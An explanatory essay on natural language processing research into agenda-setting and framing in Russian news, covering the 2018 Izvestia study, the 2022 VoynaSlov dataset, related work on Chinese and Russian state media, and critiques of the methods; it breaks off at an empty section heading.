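# Yulia Tsvetkov's Group on Framing and Information Manipulation in Russian Media

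## Agenda-setting, framing and what was known about authoritarian media by 2018

Information manipulation is the effort to steer what people believe by shaping the news that reaches them. Its best-known forms are false stories and censorship, but a government with influence over newspapers or television can influence beliefs a good deal without either. When the stock market falls, editors can lead with a foreign scandal, or report the fall accurately and blame it on another country, without printing anything a fact-checker would correct.

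Yulia Tsvetkov works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In two papers, she and her co-authors asked whether software can find manipulation of this kind. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger et al., 2018) studied 13 years of the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* and found that it mentioned the United States more often in the month after an economic downturn. Tsvetkov and Anjalie Field were then at Carnegie Mellon University, and their co-authors were from Stanford and the University of Haifa. *Challenges and Opportunities in Information Manipulation Detection* (Park, Mendelsohn et al., 2022) introduced VoynaSlov, a collection of more than 38 million social media posts by Russian news outlets and the public from before and during the invasion of Ukraine. By then Tsvetkov had moved to the University of Washington and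 Field to Stanford; Chan Young Park was at Carnegie Mellon and Julia Mendelsohn at the University of Michigan.

### Three effects of news coverage

Both teams took their vocabulary from communication research. Suppose that a country's currency loses a fifth of its value in a month.

Agenda-setting means influencing what the public considers important by choosing which topics to cover. Viewers tend to be more likely to rank the economy among the country's main problems if the news leads with the currency every night than if it leads with floods abroad. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) trace research on the effect to a 1972 study by McCombs and Shaw.

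Framing means influencing how the public understands a topic by choosing which aspects or words to stress. A reporter can present a fall in the currency as the result of government overspending, as an attack by foreign speculators, or as a hardship for pensioners who need imported medicine. All three accounts may be accurate, but they leave viewers with quite different ideas about who should do what.

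Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, describe priming as a process in which people come to judge by whatever idea is most prominent in their minds. After weeks of currency news, for example, a viewer rating the president will think of the economy first and may not consider foreign policy. Park and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the effects of both agenda-setting and framing on an audience.

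Scholars disagree about how closely agenda-setting, priming and framing are related. Scheufele (2000) argued that agenda-setting and priming rest on different premises from framing, and that the three should not be merged for the sake of a simpler theory. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar complained that researchers had defined "framing" so broadly that it overlapped with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion and explained very little. The dispute matters to anyone writing software to measure framing, because a program needs a clear definition of what to count.

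Frames can be divided into equivalence frames and emphasis frames. Equivalence frames are different wordings of logically identical information, such as "90% employment" and "10% unemployment". In the currency example, "the currency lost a fifth of its value" and "the dollar costs a quarter more" would be such a pair. Emphasis frames highlight different considerations. For example, one report on a protest may focus on free speech and another on public safety. A program can search for two competing phrases fairly easily. Emphasis is harder to detect because a reporter can focus on public safety for a whole article without using any fixed expression.

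Framing also differs from sentiment (whether the tone is positive or negative) and from stance (whether the writer is for or against something). Field and colleagues give the example of two politicians who discuss immigration in economic terms. One argues that immigrants start companies and create jobs, the other that they take jobs from citizens. They share a frame but take opposite stances, so a tool that measures only approval and disapproval would not detect the similarity. Most articles also use several frames at once.

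### Distraction in China

By 2018 political scientists had solid evidence that authoritarian governments use such methods. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal of New York University classified these methods in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018). Hard manipulation misrepresents the facts, either through censorship, which withholds bad news, or through distortion, which reports it as good news. Soft manipulation leaves the facts alone and works either through distraction, which draws attention to other material, or through selective attribution, in which the media assign blame and credit to suit the government. Distraction is thus a use of agenda-setting, and selective attribution is a kind of framing.

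The best evidence on distraction came from China. Journalists and scholars had long believed that the government employed huge numbers of people to pose as ordinary citizens online and argue with its critics. People called them the "50c party" because they were rumoured to earn 50 cents a post (5 jiao, or about eight US cents). King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, had also believed this before their research. Nobody could test it because there was no way to tell which posts the government had written. Then in December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts, nearly all from government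 agencies, and found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents for them.

The posts contained almost no argument. The researchers coded a random sample of 200 by hand and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued with the government's critics. They estimated that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and that another 14% praised officials or policies without disputing anything. The posts also came in bursts. On the day of riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district reported by 8 p.m. that it had created hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

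The district's workers might have reported only their blandest posts, so King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, by accounts that appeared in the emails. Cheerleading fell to 51% of these, but argument still made up only about 6%. The district also might not resemble the rest of China, so they looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties. They selected accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government and had ten or fewer followers. Cheerleading made up 64% of these accounts' posts.

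They then asked the account holders directly. Posing as ordinary users, they sent private messages that praised a comment and asked whether its writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Among those who replied, 59% of suspected government posters said yes, compared with 57% of people whom the leaked emails had already identified and 19% of users with no apparent link to the government. The match between the first two figures is persuasive. If only 57% of known government posters admit to the work, 59% is about what one would expect from a group made up almost entirely of such posters. Only 6.5% of the people they contacted answered, though the researchers found few differences between those who did and those who did not.

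Their most famous number, 448 million fabricated posts a year, deserves less confidence. They began with 30,215 leaked posts from a single year, multiplied by about five to allow for accounts missing from the leak, and scaled the result up by the number of internet users, first to Jiangxi and then to China. In the provincial step they multiplied the district's rate of 0.531 posts per user by an implied 20 million or so users. In the national step they divided by 14.68 million users for the same province, which raised the rate to 0.7255. Using the same user count in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. A similar slip seems to affect their estimate that the government wrote one in every 178 posts on commercial sites. They estimated that only 212 million of the roughly 80 billion posts on those sites were fabricated, which is closer to one in 380. The operation was enormous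 on any of these figures, and the finding about its content does not depend on them.

King and colleagues inferred its purpose from the timing of the bursts and from instructions in the emails to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". They granted that propaganda workers might be cheering out of institutional habit, and they could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone. In a review of work on authoritarian information control, Talgatova (2026) lists why some people resist state narratives better than others among the questions scholars still need to answer.

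### Blame and credit on Russian television

Rozenas and Stukal gathered 305,061 news reports from January 1999 to July 2016 from the online archive of Channel 1, Russia's largest state-controlled television channel. Their full article appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2019, but the results had circulated earlier, and Field and colleagues built on them. Rozenas told the podcast Stats and Stories that he and Stukal had set out to measure censorship and expected to find it.

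Rozenas and Stukal compared the channel's coverage with figures that its editors did not control: the Russia Trading System Index of share prices (RTSI), the ruble's exchange rate, the price of oil and consumer inflation. Large movements in either direction should attract more coverage than small ones, so if editors treat good and bad news alike, a graph of coverage against the day's market return should form a U. If they suppress bad news, the left side should be lower, forming a J. The study found a U, with Channel 1 as likely to mention the stock market on its worst days as on its best. The channel also did not present losses as gains, since online workers who read the reports judged the coverage negative when the indicator had done badly.

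The channel manipulated economic news through its explanations of who was responsible. Rozenas and Stukal gave a random sample of 6,706 news fragments about the Russian economy to 544 Russian-speaking coders, who decided whether each fragment contained good or bad news and whom it held responsible. The channel credited about a quarter of the good news to Vladimir Putin and, over 17 years, attributed barely any of the bad news to him. It attributed far more of the bad news than of the good to foreign powers. Rozenas said on the podcast that it also attributed more good news than bad to other Russian officials.

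Rozenas argues that state television reports bad economic news because denying a downturn would lose viewers' trust. Viewers see the prices in the shops and know which of their neighbours cannot find work. Rosenfeld's *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis under Electoral Authoritarianism* offers some support from surveys of more than 67,000 Russians, who drew accurate economic information from their own experience despite propaganda. By the same reasoning, state media would be expected to censor news that viewers cannot check, and Rozenas noted that they do hide protests and official corruption. His result therefore holds for economic news and should not be generalised to the rest of Russian television.

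Rozenas and Stukal measured censorship, distortion and selective attribution, but for distraction they referred readers to other work, including that of King and colleagues. A channel can report every fall in the stock market and still distract viewers by surrounding the report with stories about other places. Field and colleagues examined whether Russian editors did this when the economy turned down. Their team included Jennifer Pan, who had worked with King on the Chinese study.

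### Why software had concentrated on falsehood

Researchers in natural language processing had meanwhile focused mostly on fake news and censorship, largely because of how they build and test detectors. In supervised learning, the usual method, people label a set of texts with the right answers and a program learns to reproduce the labels. Fact-checkers can label false stories, and researchers can look for censorship by checking which posts have disappeared.

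No such answer exists for selective coverage. Every newspaper leaves out nearly everything that happens in a day, and nobody has a list of the stories an independent editor would have run. Leaks such as the Zhanggong emails occasionally fill the gap, but researchers cannot plan around them. Park and colleagues add that labelled examples do not yet exist in a fast-moving crisis.

Agenda-setting can be partly detected by comparing coverage with an outside measure such as a stock index, but framing requires human judgment. The standard collection of such judgments is the Media Frames Corpus. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) described a first version with several thousand news articles. Field and colleagues put the number at about 11,900, all in English and all on immigration, tobacco or same-sex marriage. Annotators used a codebook of 15 frames, including Economic,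 Morality, Crime and Punishment, and a residual "Other". They highlighted each passage that used a frame, then chose one primary frame for the whole article.

In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (2014), Boydstun, Card and colleagues made the categories broad so that they could follow frames as they spread from one policy area to another, which is impossible with a list that fits only immigration. But broad categories lose detail. "Economic", for example, covers the arguments of both politicians who disagreed about immigrants and jobs.

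With labels in hand, researchers can score a detector, and the score they most often report is F1. Suppose that 20 articles out of 100 use the Economic frame. A detector flags 25 articles, and 15 of those really do use it. Its precision, the share of its hits that are right, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

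F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Some researchers multiply F1 by 100 and would report 67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot score high by flagging everything or by flagging only the one article it is sure of. Accuracy is a poor substitute when a frame is rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of these 100 articles but have an F1 of zero. To summarize performance on all 15 frames, researchers often take the simple average of their F1 scores. This average, called macro-F1, counts a rare frame as much as a common one.

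A high F1 score on this corpus shows only that a program agrees with people who labeled English-language articles about three policy disputes. No comparable collection existed in Russian, so Field and colleagues needed a way to transfer the English labels to Russian text before they could examine how *Izvestia* wrote about the United States.

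## News about the United States after economic downturns: the 2018 study of Izvestia

*Izvestia* is one of Russia's most widely read newspapers, and after a brief period of autonomy it came under strong government influence. Field and colleagues collected 118,532 of its articles from 2003 to 2016, totaling 88 million words and averaging about 718 articles a month. Russia has seen the United States as its main rival since the Cold War, so the researchers expected that editors who wanted to distract readers from a weak economy would turn mostly to news about the US.

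### US coverage and the Russian economy

The researchers used software to find country names and merged expressions such as "U.S.A." and "Americans" into a single label. They measured US coverage in two ways. The article-level measure is the share of articles that mention the US at least twice. The word-level measure is the number of mentions divided by the total number of words.

Both measures of US coverage were higher when the Russian economy was weaker. The article-level measure had a correlation of -0.54 with the monthly RTSI, -0.69 with quarterly GDP and -0.83 with yearly GDP, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The word-level correlations were slightly weaker. The year 2008 was an exception, with high US coverage even though Russian GDP was at its peak. Field and colleagues attribute this to the American financial crisis and the presidential election between Barack Obama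 and John McCain.

The yearly correlation is the most striking of these figures but also the least informative. It rests on 14 data points, and two series that drift slowly over a decade can correlate strongly without having anything to do with each other. Field and colleagues therefore also looked at changes from one month to the next, using a test called Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the second series beyond what the second series' own past can provide. Despite the name, the test is about prediction and timing. Their simplest model was:

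change in US mentions this month = α × (change in US mentions last month) + β × (change in the RTSI last month)

All the changes are percentages, which removes most of the effect of long-term trends. If editors cover the US more after a downturn, β should be negative. It was -0.352 for the word-level measure (p = 0.033) and -0.311 for the article-level measure (p = 0.035).

If the market falls by 10% in a month when US coverage holds steady, the model predicts that US mentions will rise by about 3.5% (0.352 × 10%) the next month. This increase is relative, so 20 mentions per 10,000 words in *Izvestia* would become 20.7. In a month of average size, that is about 37 extra mentions across 718 articles, which few readers would notice. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, of about 0.3% to 6.8%.

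When Field and colleagues added the market's change from two months earlier, it had no significant effect. Coverage of the United States did not predict the market, and they found no Granger causality in quarterly or yearly data. They concluded that the newspaper responded within about a month and called the result a clear case of agenda-setting.

A one-month lag is a little odd for a strategy of distraction. The Chinese propaganda workers in the Zhanggong leak responded to a riot on the same day, and a newspaper could change its front page almost as fast. But the model includes only the previous month's market change, so it cannot detect a response in the same month. If shares crashed on 3 October and *Izvestia* filled the rest of the month with American news, the model would relate the crash only to November's coverage.

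### Transferring English frames to Russian

Field and colleagues then asked how the newspaper framed the US. They used English passages with frame labels from the Media Frames Corpus to build a lexicon for each frame, a list of words whose presence in a text they took as a sign of that frame.

They began by scoring every English word by its pointwise mutual information with each frame, which measures how much more common the word is in passages with that frame than in the corpus as a whole:

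I(F, w) = log [P(w | F) / P(w)]

If "filibuster" makes up 0.04% of the words in Political passages and 0.01% of all words, the ratio is 4 and the score is log 4. A word equally common everywhere scores zero. The researchers dropped very rare and very common words and kept the 250 highest-scoring words for each frame.

The researchers translated these lists into Russian with Google Translate, but a direct translation was a poor fit for *Izvestia*. The Political list, for example, included "gubernatorial" and "Republican-controlled". The researchers therefore used word embeddings, which represent each word as 200 numbers learned from the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each frame, they added up the embeddings of the translated words to find the list's centre, then collected up to 1,000 Russian words that lay close enough to it. They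 kept only these neighbours, not the translations, so that the lexicons would not be too American. After further filtering, each lexicon had 100 to 300 words. The Russian Political lexicon included words for "bills" and "parliamentary".

An article counted as using a frame if it contained at least three words from that frame's lexicon. One article could therefore use several frames, and its primary frame was the one with the most matching words.

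In English, Field and colleagues could check the method against human labels. On articles about immigration, it picked the right primary frame 57.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% and 58.4% for two earlier systems. On the harder task of finding every frame in an article, its F1 scores ranged from 0.80 for Political and for Legality to 0.25 for External Regulation and Reputation, which covers a country's relations with other countries and its standing abroad. Its average across frames (macro-F1) was about 0.60, compared with 0.58 for a standard classifier trained directly on the labels. The lexicons therefore performed no worse in English, and the researchers could also transfer them to another language.

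The researchers had no labels in Russian, so they tested the word lists instead. They showed two native speakers the name of a frame and six words, five from that frame's lexicon and one from another frame's lexicon, and asked which word did not belong. Each speaker saw 15 such sets per frame. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The speakers chose the correct word every time for Economic but only 40% of the time for Fairness and Equality.

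The frames that matter most are the ones that *Izvestia* used unusually often in articles about the US. Field and colleagues named five:

| Frame | F1 on English articles | Intruders found in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| External Regulation and Reputation | 0.25 | 97% |
| Morality | 0.31 | 60% |
| Political | 0.80 | 80% |
| Public Sentiment | 0.54 | 70% |
| Security and Defense | 0.63 | 63% |

Morality did badly in both tests, although its English F1 rose to 0.65 on articles about same-sex marriage, where moral arguments are much more common. The Russian words for External Regulation clearly belong together, but the English version of the method was very poor at finding that frame in articles. The intruder test shows whether a list is coherent, but a coherent list can still be bad at detecting a frame. Nobody measured how often a Russian article with three words from a lexicon used the frame.

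Some of the links between these frames and the US also come from the lexicons themselves. In an article about cooling relations between Russia and the US, the words that counted towards External Regulation included "Washington" and "Bush". "Congress" counted towards Political, and "Democrats" and "Republicans" towards Public Sentiment. An article about American politics will contain such words however the writer frames it. Long articles are also more likely both to mention the US twice and to contain three words from any given lexicon, which would make every frame look more closely connected with the US than it is.

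### Words that became more common after downturns

To study the effect of downturns, Field and colleagues took the 10% of months in which the RTSI fell most and the 10% in which it rose most, about 16 months each. Within the US articles that used a given frame, they listed the 500 words whose use increased most in the month after a large fall and the 500 whose use decreased most in the month after a large rise. They kept the words that appeared on both lists.

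The resulting lists for Security and Defense and for Crime and Punishment were coherent, with words such as "bombs", "missiles", "Guantanamo", "Iraq" and "North Korea". The frequency of the Security and Defense words in articles about the United States had a correlation of -0.49 with the RTSI. In a Granger test, a change in the RTSI predicted a change in the frequency of these words the next month (p = 0.0051).

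That p-value is much weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose words that had become more frequent after the market's worst months and less frequent after its best ones, and they appear to have tested those words on a period that included the same months. Months with extreme market movements also have the most influence on a regression. Even if word frequencies were unrelated to the market, some words would fit the pattern by chance, and a test on the same data would tend to confirm the fit. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, warn that analysts who use the same documents to discover a measure and to estimate an effect can mistake noise for a real effect. They recommend using one part of the documents for discovery and the other for the test. Field and colleagues could have chosen their words from 2003 to 2009, for example, and tested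 them on 2010 to 2016. The result for total US mentions does not have this problem, because it involved no selection of words.

Field and colleagues also read a sample of articles from the months after downturns and found three common strategies:

- Some articles villainized the US. They described American troops as "Nazi" or the campaign in Iraq as "barbaric", or dwelt on the prison at Guantanamo Bay.
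- Others described threats to the US, often in passing. One, about the conflict between Israel and Palestine, mentioned tighter security in America. Another predicted that a new terrorist would simply replace one whom US forces had killed.
- A third group promoted Russia's military over America's, for instance by asserting that US missile defence posed no real threat to Russia's nuclear forces.

The examples make the statistics easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence that downturns caused such coverage. The researchers picked articles that contained the security words, so the articles were likely to be about security. A report that mentions American involvement after a terror attack in Paris could appear in any newspaper, whether or not there was a downturn. The researchers did not report how common each strategy was, or whether *Izvestia* ran fewer such articles when the market was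 rising.

### Distraction, blame or a shared cause

The study's firmest result is that Izvestia mentioned the US more after market falls. It is less clear that editors were trying to distract anyone.

Alternatively, something else may have moved both the market and the news. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) explains that in a Granger test, one series can falsely appear to cause another when a third influences both with a delay. Suppose that Washington announces sanctions on Russia on 25 March. Investors sell at once, so the RTSI ends March lower, but newspapers cover the dispute for weeks and most of the articles appear in April. The regression would show a market fall followed by a rise in US coverage, even if no editor had considered the market. It would show no effect in the reverse direction, which is also what Field and colleagues found.

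The financial crisis of 2008, for example, began in the US, was a huge story about the US, and brought down Russian shares that autumn. Field and colleagues treated 2008 as an exception to the yearly pattern, but the crisis may well have strengthened their result in the monthly data. They could have reduced this problem by adding likely shared causes to the model, such as the dates of sanctions or the state of the American stock market.

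Alternatively, the newspaper may have been blaming the US for the downturn. Rozenas told Stats and Stories that when Channel 1 blamed foreign governments for bad economic news, it blamed "especially the United States". If *Izvestia* did the same, its mentions of the US would rise after every fall in the market. An article blaming the US for the weak ruble would keep readers' attention on the ruble rather than distract them from it, but Field and colleagues' measures would count it the same way as an article about Guantanamo.

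A newspaper can blame the Americans for a market crash and also distract readers from it with coverage of the war in Iraq. The articles that Field and colleagues describe are mostly about war and terrorism, which suggests that at least some of the US coverage was not about blame for the economy. To find out how much, one would have to check whether the additional articles after a downturn mention the Russian economy. Distraction need not involve foreign news. In the Comparative Politics Newsletter, Rozenas and Stukal cite research showing that Italian media under Silvio Berlusconi emphasized entertainment more in difficult times.

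Editors might also report foreign troubles to make conditions at home look better. Field and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that articles about threats to the US made Russia seem a preferable home. Adıgüzel (2025), in *Propaganda during economic crises*, found evidence of this strategy in some 700,000 articles from two major Turkish newspapers and an online outlet. During an economic crisis, pro-government outlets increased their coverage of foreign economies by 48%. Negative news about foreign economies also increased markedly in these outlets compared with opposition media.

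The *Izvestia* study does not compare the newspaper with opposition media. If independent Russian newspapers also wrote more about the US after market falls, a shared cause would be the more likely explanation, whereas the case for manipulation would be much stronger if only government-influenced newspapers did so.

### A retest on VKontakte

Eichel, Lapesa and Schulte im Walde (2022), in *Investigating Independence vs. Control*, made this comparison using posts on VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social media platform. They used 14,910 posts from 17 January to 9 March 2018 by two state-controlled outlets, RT and TASS, and two independent ones, Meduza and RBC. They counted mentions of Russia and of 13 foreign countries or groups of countries, not just the US, and compared these counts with the RTSI over periods of one to seven days.

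They found no clear sign that state outlets mentioned the US more often when the market fell. The weekly correlation between the RTSI and the share of state outlets' posts that mentioned the US was -0.12, close to zero and not significant. In regressions modelled on those of Field and colleagues, no estimate for state outlets' coverage of the US was significant. One estimate for independent outlets was significant, but it was positive, meaning that their coverage of the US tended to rise after the market rose.

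Results for other countries were inconsistent. Mentions of the Near East increased after market falls, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, but in independent outlets as well as state ones. Of the 15 significant regression estimates for state outlets' coverage of all foreign countries, 11 were positive. Adding an outlet's status (state or independent) to the model did not help predict its coverage. Eichel and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because RBC, though independent, wrote about Ukraine much as the state outlets did. They saw some signs of distraction but called the overall results mixed, which seems generous to the hypothesis.

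Even so, the retest does not refute the original study. Field and colleagues needed almost 14 years of data to find a small effect, delayed by about a month, with a p-value of 0.033. Eichel and colleagues had 52 days of data, enough for seven weekly data points but not for two full months after a market fall, so they could not have detected the *Izvestia* effect if it had been there.

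## Wartime posts on VKontakte and Twitter: the 2022 study

Park and colleagues collected posts from more than 40 outlets, while Eichel and colleagues had 52 days of posts from four. Park and colleagues' data begins in January 2021, over a year before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They chose this early start because many observers believed that Russia had planned the invasion long in advance and that its media might have prepared the public for it.

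### How the researchers built VoynaSlov

The researchers began with a list of Russian news outlets from Wikipedia, added other media accounts that those outlets followed on Twitter, and repeated this step until they found no new outlets. At the time, Twitter labeled accounts that it considered affiliated with the Russian state, and the researchers used these labels to divide the outlets. After a fluent Russian speaker checked the list, it contained 23 state-affiliated outlets, such as RT and the news agency TASS, and 20 independent ones, such as Meduza and the television channel TV Rain.

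The team downloaded these outlets' tweets and their VK posts, along with the public's comments on the VK posts. Most posts are headlines or short summaries. One from RT in January 2022, for example, reported Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's claim that the US was nudging Ukraine towards provocations against Russia.

The researchers also wanted tweets by the general public, but Twitter's search reached back only seven days, so they had to collect them as the war went on. They searched for 264 words and hashtags and gathered 17 million tweets between 24 February and 31 May 2022. The rest of the collection breaks down as follows:

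| | State-affiliated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| VK posts before the invasion | 333,000 | 143,000 |
| VK posts after the invasion | 94,000 | 27,000 |
| VK comments before the invasion | 11 million | 3 million |
| VK comments after the invasion | 6 million | 430,000 |
| Outlets' tweets before the invasion | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| Outlets' tweets after the invasion | 109,000 | 36,000 |

News outlets wrote only about 816,000 of the 38 million items, or 2%. The study's findings about agenda-setting and how outlets framed the news are based on these items.

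Park and colleagues published only the posts' ID numbers, not their text. This complies with VK's terms and lets users delete what they have written, which matters because Russia imprisons people for posts. But anyone repeating the study must download the posts again and will get only those that still exist. VK's moderators had already deleted some while the team was collecting them.

On 4 March 2022, Vladimir Putin signed a law that punishes "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison. TV Rain and Radio Liberty temporarily suspended operations, and other independent outlets, including *Novaya Gazeta*, said they would stop covering the invasion. State-affiliated outlets published 2.3 VK posts for every post by an independent outlet before the invasion, and 3.5 afterwards. The ratio of comments rose much more, from less than four to one to about 14 to one. Novaya Gazeta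 Europe's *Armchair peacekeepers* (2023) reports that many opponents of the invasion left VK after the law passed. In the wartime data, the researchers were therefore comparing a largely intact group of state-affiliated outlets with what remained of the independent ones.

### Which outlets are independent?

The business news group RBC shows how uncertain the labels are. Park and colleagues counted it as state-affiliated, while Eichel and colleagues counted it as independent because of its financing. *Priming for War* (La Lova, 2025) classifies RBC's television channel as state-controlled from mid-2016. In May of that year, RBC dismissed its managers under government pressure after publishing investigations into Putin's family and the Panama Papers. A businessman with close ties to the Kremlin later bought the group.

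The posts in Eichel and colleagues' study date from 2018, well after the takeover. RBC wrote 1,823 of the 3,723 posts in their independent group, so if La Lova's date is right for the whole company, nearly half of that group was mislabelled. This could help explain why they found so little difference between state and independent outlets.

Park and colleagues' groups are also very mixed. The independent group includes the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, the rights group OVD-Info, which tracks political arrests, and Voice of America, which the US government funds. The state-affiliated group includes the Ministry of Defence but not Channel 1. Differences between the groups may therefore reflect the contrast between a ministry and its political opponents as much as the effect of state control on journalism. The researchers warn that outlets labelled independent may not be free of state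 influence, especially since the invasion.

### Which outlets covered the war more?

Western commentators speculated in 2022 that Russian state media were hiding the war from the public. This would be a drastic form of agenda-setting, and Park and colleagues looked for it in two ways.

They first used topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. A model might put "vaccine", "coronavirus" and "omicron" in one topic and "team", "gold" and "Olympics" in another. It then estimates how much of each post belongs to each topic, so researchers can compare averages across outlets. Researchers don't have to specify the topics in advance, which is useful in a new crisis, but they have to interpret each one afterwards.

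The researchers trained two such models on VK posts from January 2021 to mid-May 2022. The structural topic model uses only the words in a post, not their order, and lets a topic's frequency vary with the date and the type of outlet. The contextualized topic model also uses numerical representations of whole passages, produced by a language model trained on other text, so it can take some account of context. The team tried each model with 10, 20 and 30 topics and kept the versions that looked most coherent, which had 20 topics for the structural model and 30 for the contextualized one.

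The three topics that clearly concerned Ukraine or the military became much more common in both groups of outlets in late February 2022. Each made up a larger share of state-affiliated posts than of independent ones.

The second method was to count the posts that contained words such as "war" or "operation". This gave the opposite result, with independent outlets mentioning the war in a much higher proportion of their posts, especially after the invasion. The researchers also read a random sample of posts, and their impression matched the word counts.

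One likely cause of the disagreement is the vocabulary of the main Ukraine topic. Its top words include "DNR" and "LNR", the Russian abbreviations for the self-proclaimed Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics, along with "Mariupol", "Donbass" and "peaceful residents". Park and colleagues suspected that the topic captured explicitly pro-Russian coverage. An independent report on the bombing of Kharkiv might contain few of these words and so score low on the topic.

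Later research supports their suspicion. *Interpretable Computational Approaches to Propaganda* compared Russian state media with social media and found that the names of the two republics were distinctive of state media, while words such as "war" and "soldier" were distinctive of social media. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, found a similar split between the original Russian Wikipedia and a copy that its editors had revised to comply with Russian law. They scored each word by how much it contributed to the difference between the two versions:

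contribution of w = P(w | A) × log₂ [P(w | A) / P(w | B)]

A word that makes up 0.4% of version A and 0.1% of version B contributes 0.004 × 2 = 0.008. The formula resembles the one that Field and colleagues used for their frame lexicons but gives more weight to common words. About 20% of the 50 or so most distinctive words in the original referred directly to war. In the revised copy, none of the most distinctive words did, but 14% were euphemisms for war or parts of such euphemisms, and 10% implied recognition of the breakaway republics.

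A higher average for state-affiliated outlets on the military topic need not mean that they wrote more about the war. The topic's top words include "districts", "aviation", "fleet" and "exercises", which would fit a report on routine peacetime manoeuvres. The state-affiliated group includes the Ministry of Defence's own account, which presumably posts often about such manoeuvres. The averages also cover the whole period since January 2021, and about 80% of the VK posts predate the invasion.

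The word counts may err in the other direction. A post that described Russian troops "liberating" a town would not count unless it also contained a word on the list. Independent posts on VK were also about twice as long, averaging 51 words against 26, so each word had more chances to appear. Some of the extra length probably comes from a standard notice that Russian law required outlets to attach to their posts if the government had designated them "foreign agents". Words from this notice appear near the top of at least four of the contextualized model's 30 topics.

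The word counts seem more believable, mainly because the researchers' own reading agreed with them. Having people label a few hundred wartime posts from each group as about the war or not could have settled the question. Both methods show that state-affiliated outlets covered the war, and covered it more once it began. Alyukov, Semenov and Kunilovskaya, in *Propaganda Setbacks and Appropriation of Anti-war language*, likewise called the war the most important topic in Russia's information space for more than half a year.

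Studies of television also suggest that state control tends to increase coverage of Ukraine. La Lova analysed 2.3 million news items from 2009 to 2019, from eight television networks and the private news agency Interfax. A program labelled each item with the country it was mainly about, and its labels matched those of human readers for 88% of a 500-item test set. La Lova then compared RBC's television channel before and after the 2016 takeover, using Interfax as a benchmark. Both focused on business, and events in Ukraine should have affected their coverage similarly, so the takeover is a plausible cause of any rise in RBC's coverage relative to Interfax's. RBC's share of news about Ukraine rose by about 37% to 40%, depending on the date chosen for the takeover and the data included.

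This design suits the question better than comparing two groups of outlets, because it follows one outlet through a change of control. It still depends on a single takeover and a single benchmark, and other changes at RBC in 2016 could have contributed. The evidence that RBC came to resemble state television is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between RBC's wording and Channel 1's rose only from 0.286 to 0.299, while its similarity to Interfax, which the state had not taken over, rose from 0.317 to 0.413.

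La Lova's data end before the full-scale invasion. In a December 2025 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Anton Shirikov applied a structural topic model to Channel 1's prime-time news and reported results up to July 2025. Coverage of the army and the war grew rapidly after the invasion and displaced much of the sport, culture and human-interest news. As the war dragged on, the channel covered it less and restored some of the lighter material. Even in the early months, international politics got more coverage than the war, and much of that international coverage presented the invasion as part of Russia's confrontation with the West. The measured amount of war coverage therefore depends heavily on whether those reports are included. Shirikov did not compare Channel 1 with independent outlets, so his results cannot show whether state or independent media covered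 the war more, but they do show that Russia's main channel was not hiding it.

### "War" and "operation"

Park and colleagues' clearest result is that independent and state-affiliated outlets framed the invasion differently. Among posts that used either "war" or "operation", independent outlets strongly preferred "war" after the invasion, while state-affiliated outlets more often used "operation", from the official phrase "special military operation". Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *Engagement with pro- and anti-regime framing of the war in Ukraine*, suggest that the Kremlin may have chosen this phrase to avoid the legal and domestic risks of a declared war and to preserve an impression of Russian superiority.

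State-affiliated editors had little choice. An interviewee in Global Voices' *The main effort of Russian propaganda language is to give the impression* (2023) describes a written instruction from the presidential administration to a media outlet on 28 February 2022 that banned the word "war" and offered "special operation" and "liberation" as substitutes. The censorship law followed four days later.

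The contrast is therefore good evidence that the government imposed a frame on the media. It is a much weaker test of the software, because anyone who had read the rules would have known which two words to count. The count also cannot distinguish belief from obedience, since a post by an independent editor in Moscow who wrote "special operation" to stay out of prison would count the same as one from TASS. Several outlets in the independent group, such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle, have their headquarters abroad, which may account for part of the difference. Comparing the first days of the invasion with the weeks after 4 March would show how much the law changed the outlets' wording, but the researchers combined the whole wartime period.

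Using the word "war" does not show that someone opposed the invasion either. One hashtag the team used to collect tweets translates as "there has been war in Donbas for eight years", a common argument for the invasion. Global Voices' *War is war* (2022) found that people commenting on VK used "war" far more than "special operation" despite the ban, and that some of them supported the war.

### Fifteen American frames

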